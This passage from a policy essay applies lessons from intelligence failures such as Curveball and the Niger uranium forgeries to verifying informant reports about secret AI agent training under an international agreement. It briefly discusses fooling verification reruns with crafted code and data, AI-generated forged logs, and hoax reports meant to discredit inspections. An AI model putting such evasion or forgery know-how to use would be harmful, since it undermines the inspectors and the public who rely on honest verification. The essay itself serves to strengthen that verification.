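The factor of ten in the example is invented, and a real report could be much stronger or weaker evidence. Five tests would help the verifier judge how strong a report is, and Curveball would have failed the first four.

| Test | What it showed, or could have shown, about Curveball | What to check in an AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Access: could this person know? | His employer had fired him, and he was abroad during the "accident" | Pay records, staff lists, accounts on the computing cluster |
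| Checkable detail: could any of it prove false? | A wall blocked the laboratories' route | Dates of training jobs, numbers of chips, suppliers' names |
| Independent confirmation | His supposed colleagues did not know him | Other staff, electricity use, suppliers' records |
| Direct questioning | He could not explain the wall | Technical questions from someone who has trained agents |
| A record of doubts | Warnings existed but did not reach Powell | A file on each source, linked to every report that uses it |

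Details help confirm a report only if the source could not have got them elsewhere. Some of Curveball's details were correct, but a sceptical CIA officer pointed out that they might have come from public material, or might show only that he had visited a building. An AI engineer can learn from published papers how companies train agents, so a convincing technical description proves little. The name of an internal project and the night its training job crashed would be much better evidence.

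Confirmation should come from someone with separate access, as when Alibek confirmed and extended Pasechnik's account. The verifier also needs to know who introduced each source. The Defense Intelligence Agency's reports on defectors supplied by the Iraqi National Congress did not mention the group, according to The New York Times, so a reader could not tell that two defectors had come through the same organisation.

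Anonymous channels make it hard to tell whether reports come from different people, since one engineer could send five reports under five names. A small office within the verifier could keep the identities of people who report in person and tell analysts only whether two reports share a source. For fully anonymous reports, analysts should assume that similar ones may come from the same person until some detail suggests otherwise.

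### Logs, code and forged documents

Some claims about AI are easier to check than claims about germ weapons. If an engineer says that a declared coding assistant is really an agent, inspectors can examine its training code and test the model. Baker and colleagues also describe rerunning parts of a declared training job on secure chips to see whether the declared code and data produce the results the company reported. An engineer could tell inspectors which job is most worth rerunning. The method is not yet secure, because researchers still need ways to detect code and data designed to fool it. It also requires the company to hand over the code and data, so it cannot confirm a report about a data centre that inspectors have not found.

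Documents are becoming less useful as evidence. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome papers that supposedly recorded a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. When the International Atomic Energy Agency obtained copies, it quickly recognised them as forgeries. They contained misspellings, wrong titles and an outdated law, and one referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA could have found the same mistakes but did not examine the papers for months. Kamel dismissed another document, faxed to inspectors, partly because its first phrase was wrong.

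A forger with a current AI model would make fewer such mistakes. The model could produce hundreds of internal emails, a year of training logs and a history of code changes, and check that all the dates agreed. It could also forge years of committee minutes like those that supported Iraq's account of its aluminium tubes. An accuser could use AI to invent a secret project, and a guilty company could use it to invent innocent records. A company could also dismiss a genuine leak as an AI forgery.

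The verifier should therefore give most weight to evidence that a forger could not have created after the event. If the verifier already holds a cryptographic hash of a log, a matching log must have existed when it received the hash. A match rules out later rewriting, but it doesn't prove the log was accurate. Records held by suppliers are also harder to falsify, as in Iraq.

A leaked model is stronger evidence than a leaked memo in one respect, because inspectors can run it and see whether it works as an agent. But they would still need to find out who trained it. A rival could train an openly available model to act autonomously and claim to have taken it from the accused company's servers. Inspectors could look for saved versions of the same model at the company, or ask the informant to explain how training changed it.

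### False reports meant to discredit the system

Rotblat worried about false reports and compared them to hoax bomb threats, which disrupt air travel but which societies learn to manage. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an airline can search an aircraft in a few hours, while inspecting a foreign data centre may need diplomatic approval. AI could also write thousands of different, plausible false reports at almost no cost.

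A cheating government could use hoaxes to make true reports less useful, even if nobody believed the hoaxes. In the earlier example, 5 per cent of innocent companies produced a report. If hoaxes raised that to 25 per cent, a report would be only twice as likely when a programme existed as when none did, and would raise the probability of a programme from 2 per cent to only 4 per cent. True reports would be as common as before, but the verifier would have good reason to ignore most of them.

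Keeping the reporting channels separate would limit the damage from false reports. Hoaxes sent through a website should not lead the verifier to give less weight to what an identified engineer says in a private meeting. For anonymous reports, the verifier could ask for one fact that it can easily check before investigating further. Penalties for deliberate lies may deter some people who could be punished under the agreement, but they won't deter a foreign intelligence service, and they must not apply to honest mistakes.

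One convincing hoax could do more harm than thousands of poor ones. A government could send a loyal engineer to report a secret data centre, let inspectors find an ordinary warehouse, and then use the failure to argue against the next inspection. The verifier can reduce this risk by hiding which inspections were based on a report. It should also record which details proved true, because accurate inside information in a false report would suggest that a company insider had helped to write it, and the verifier would have reason to find out who.
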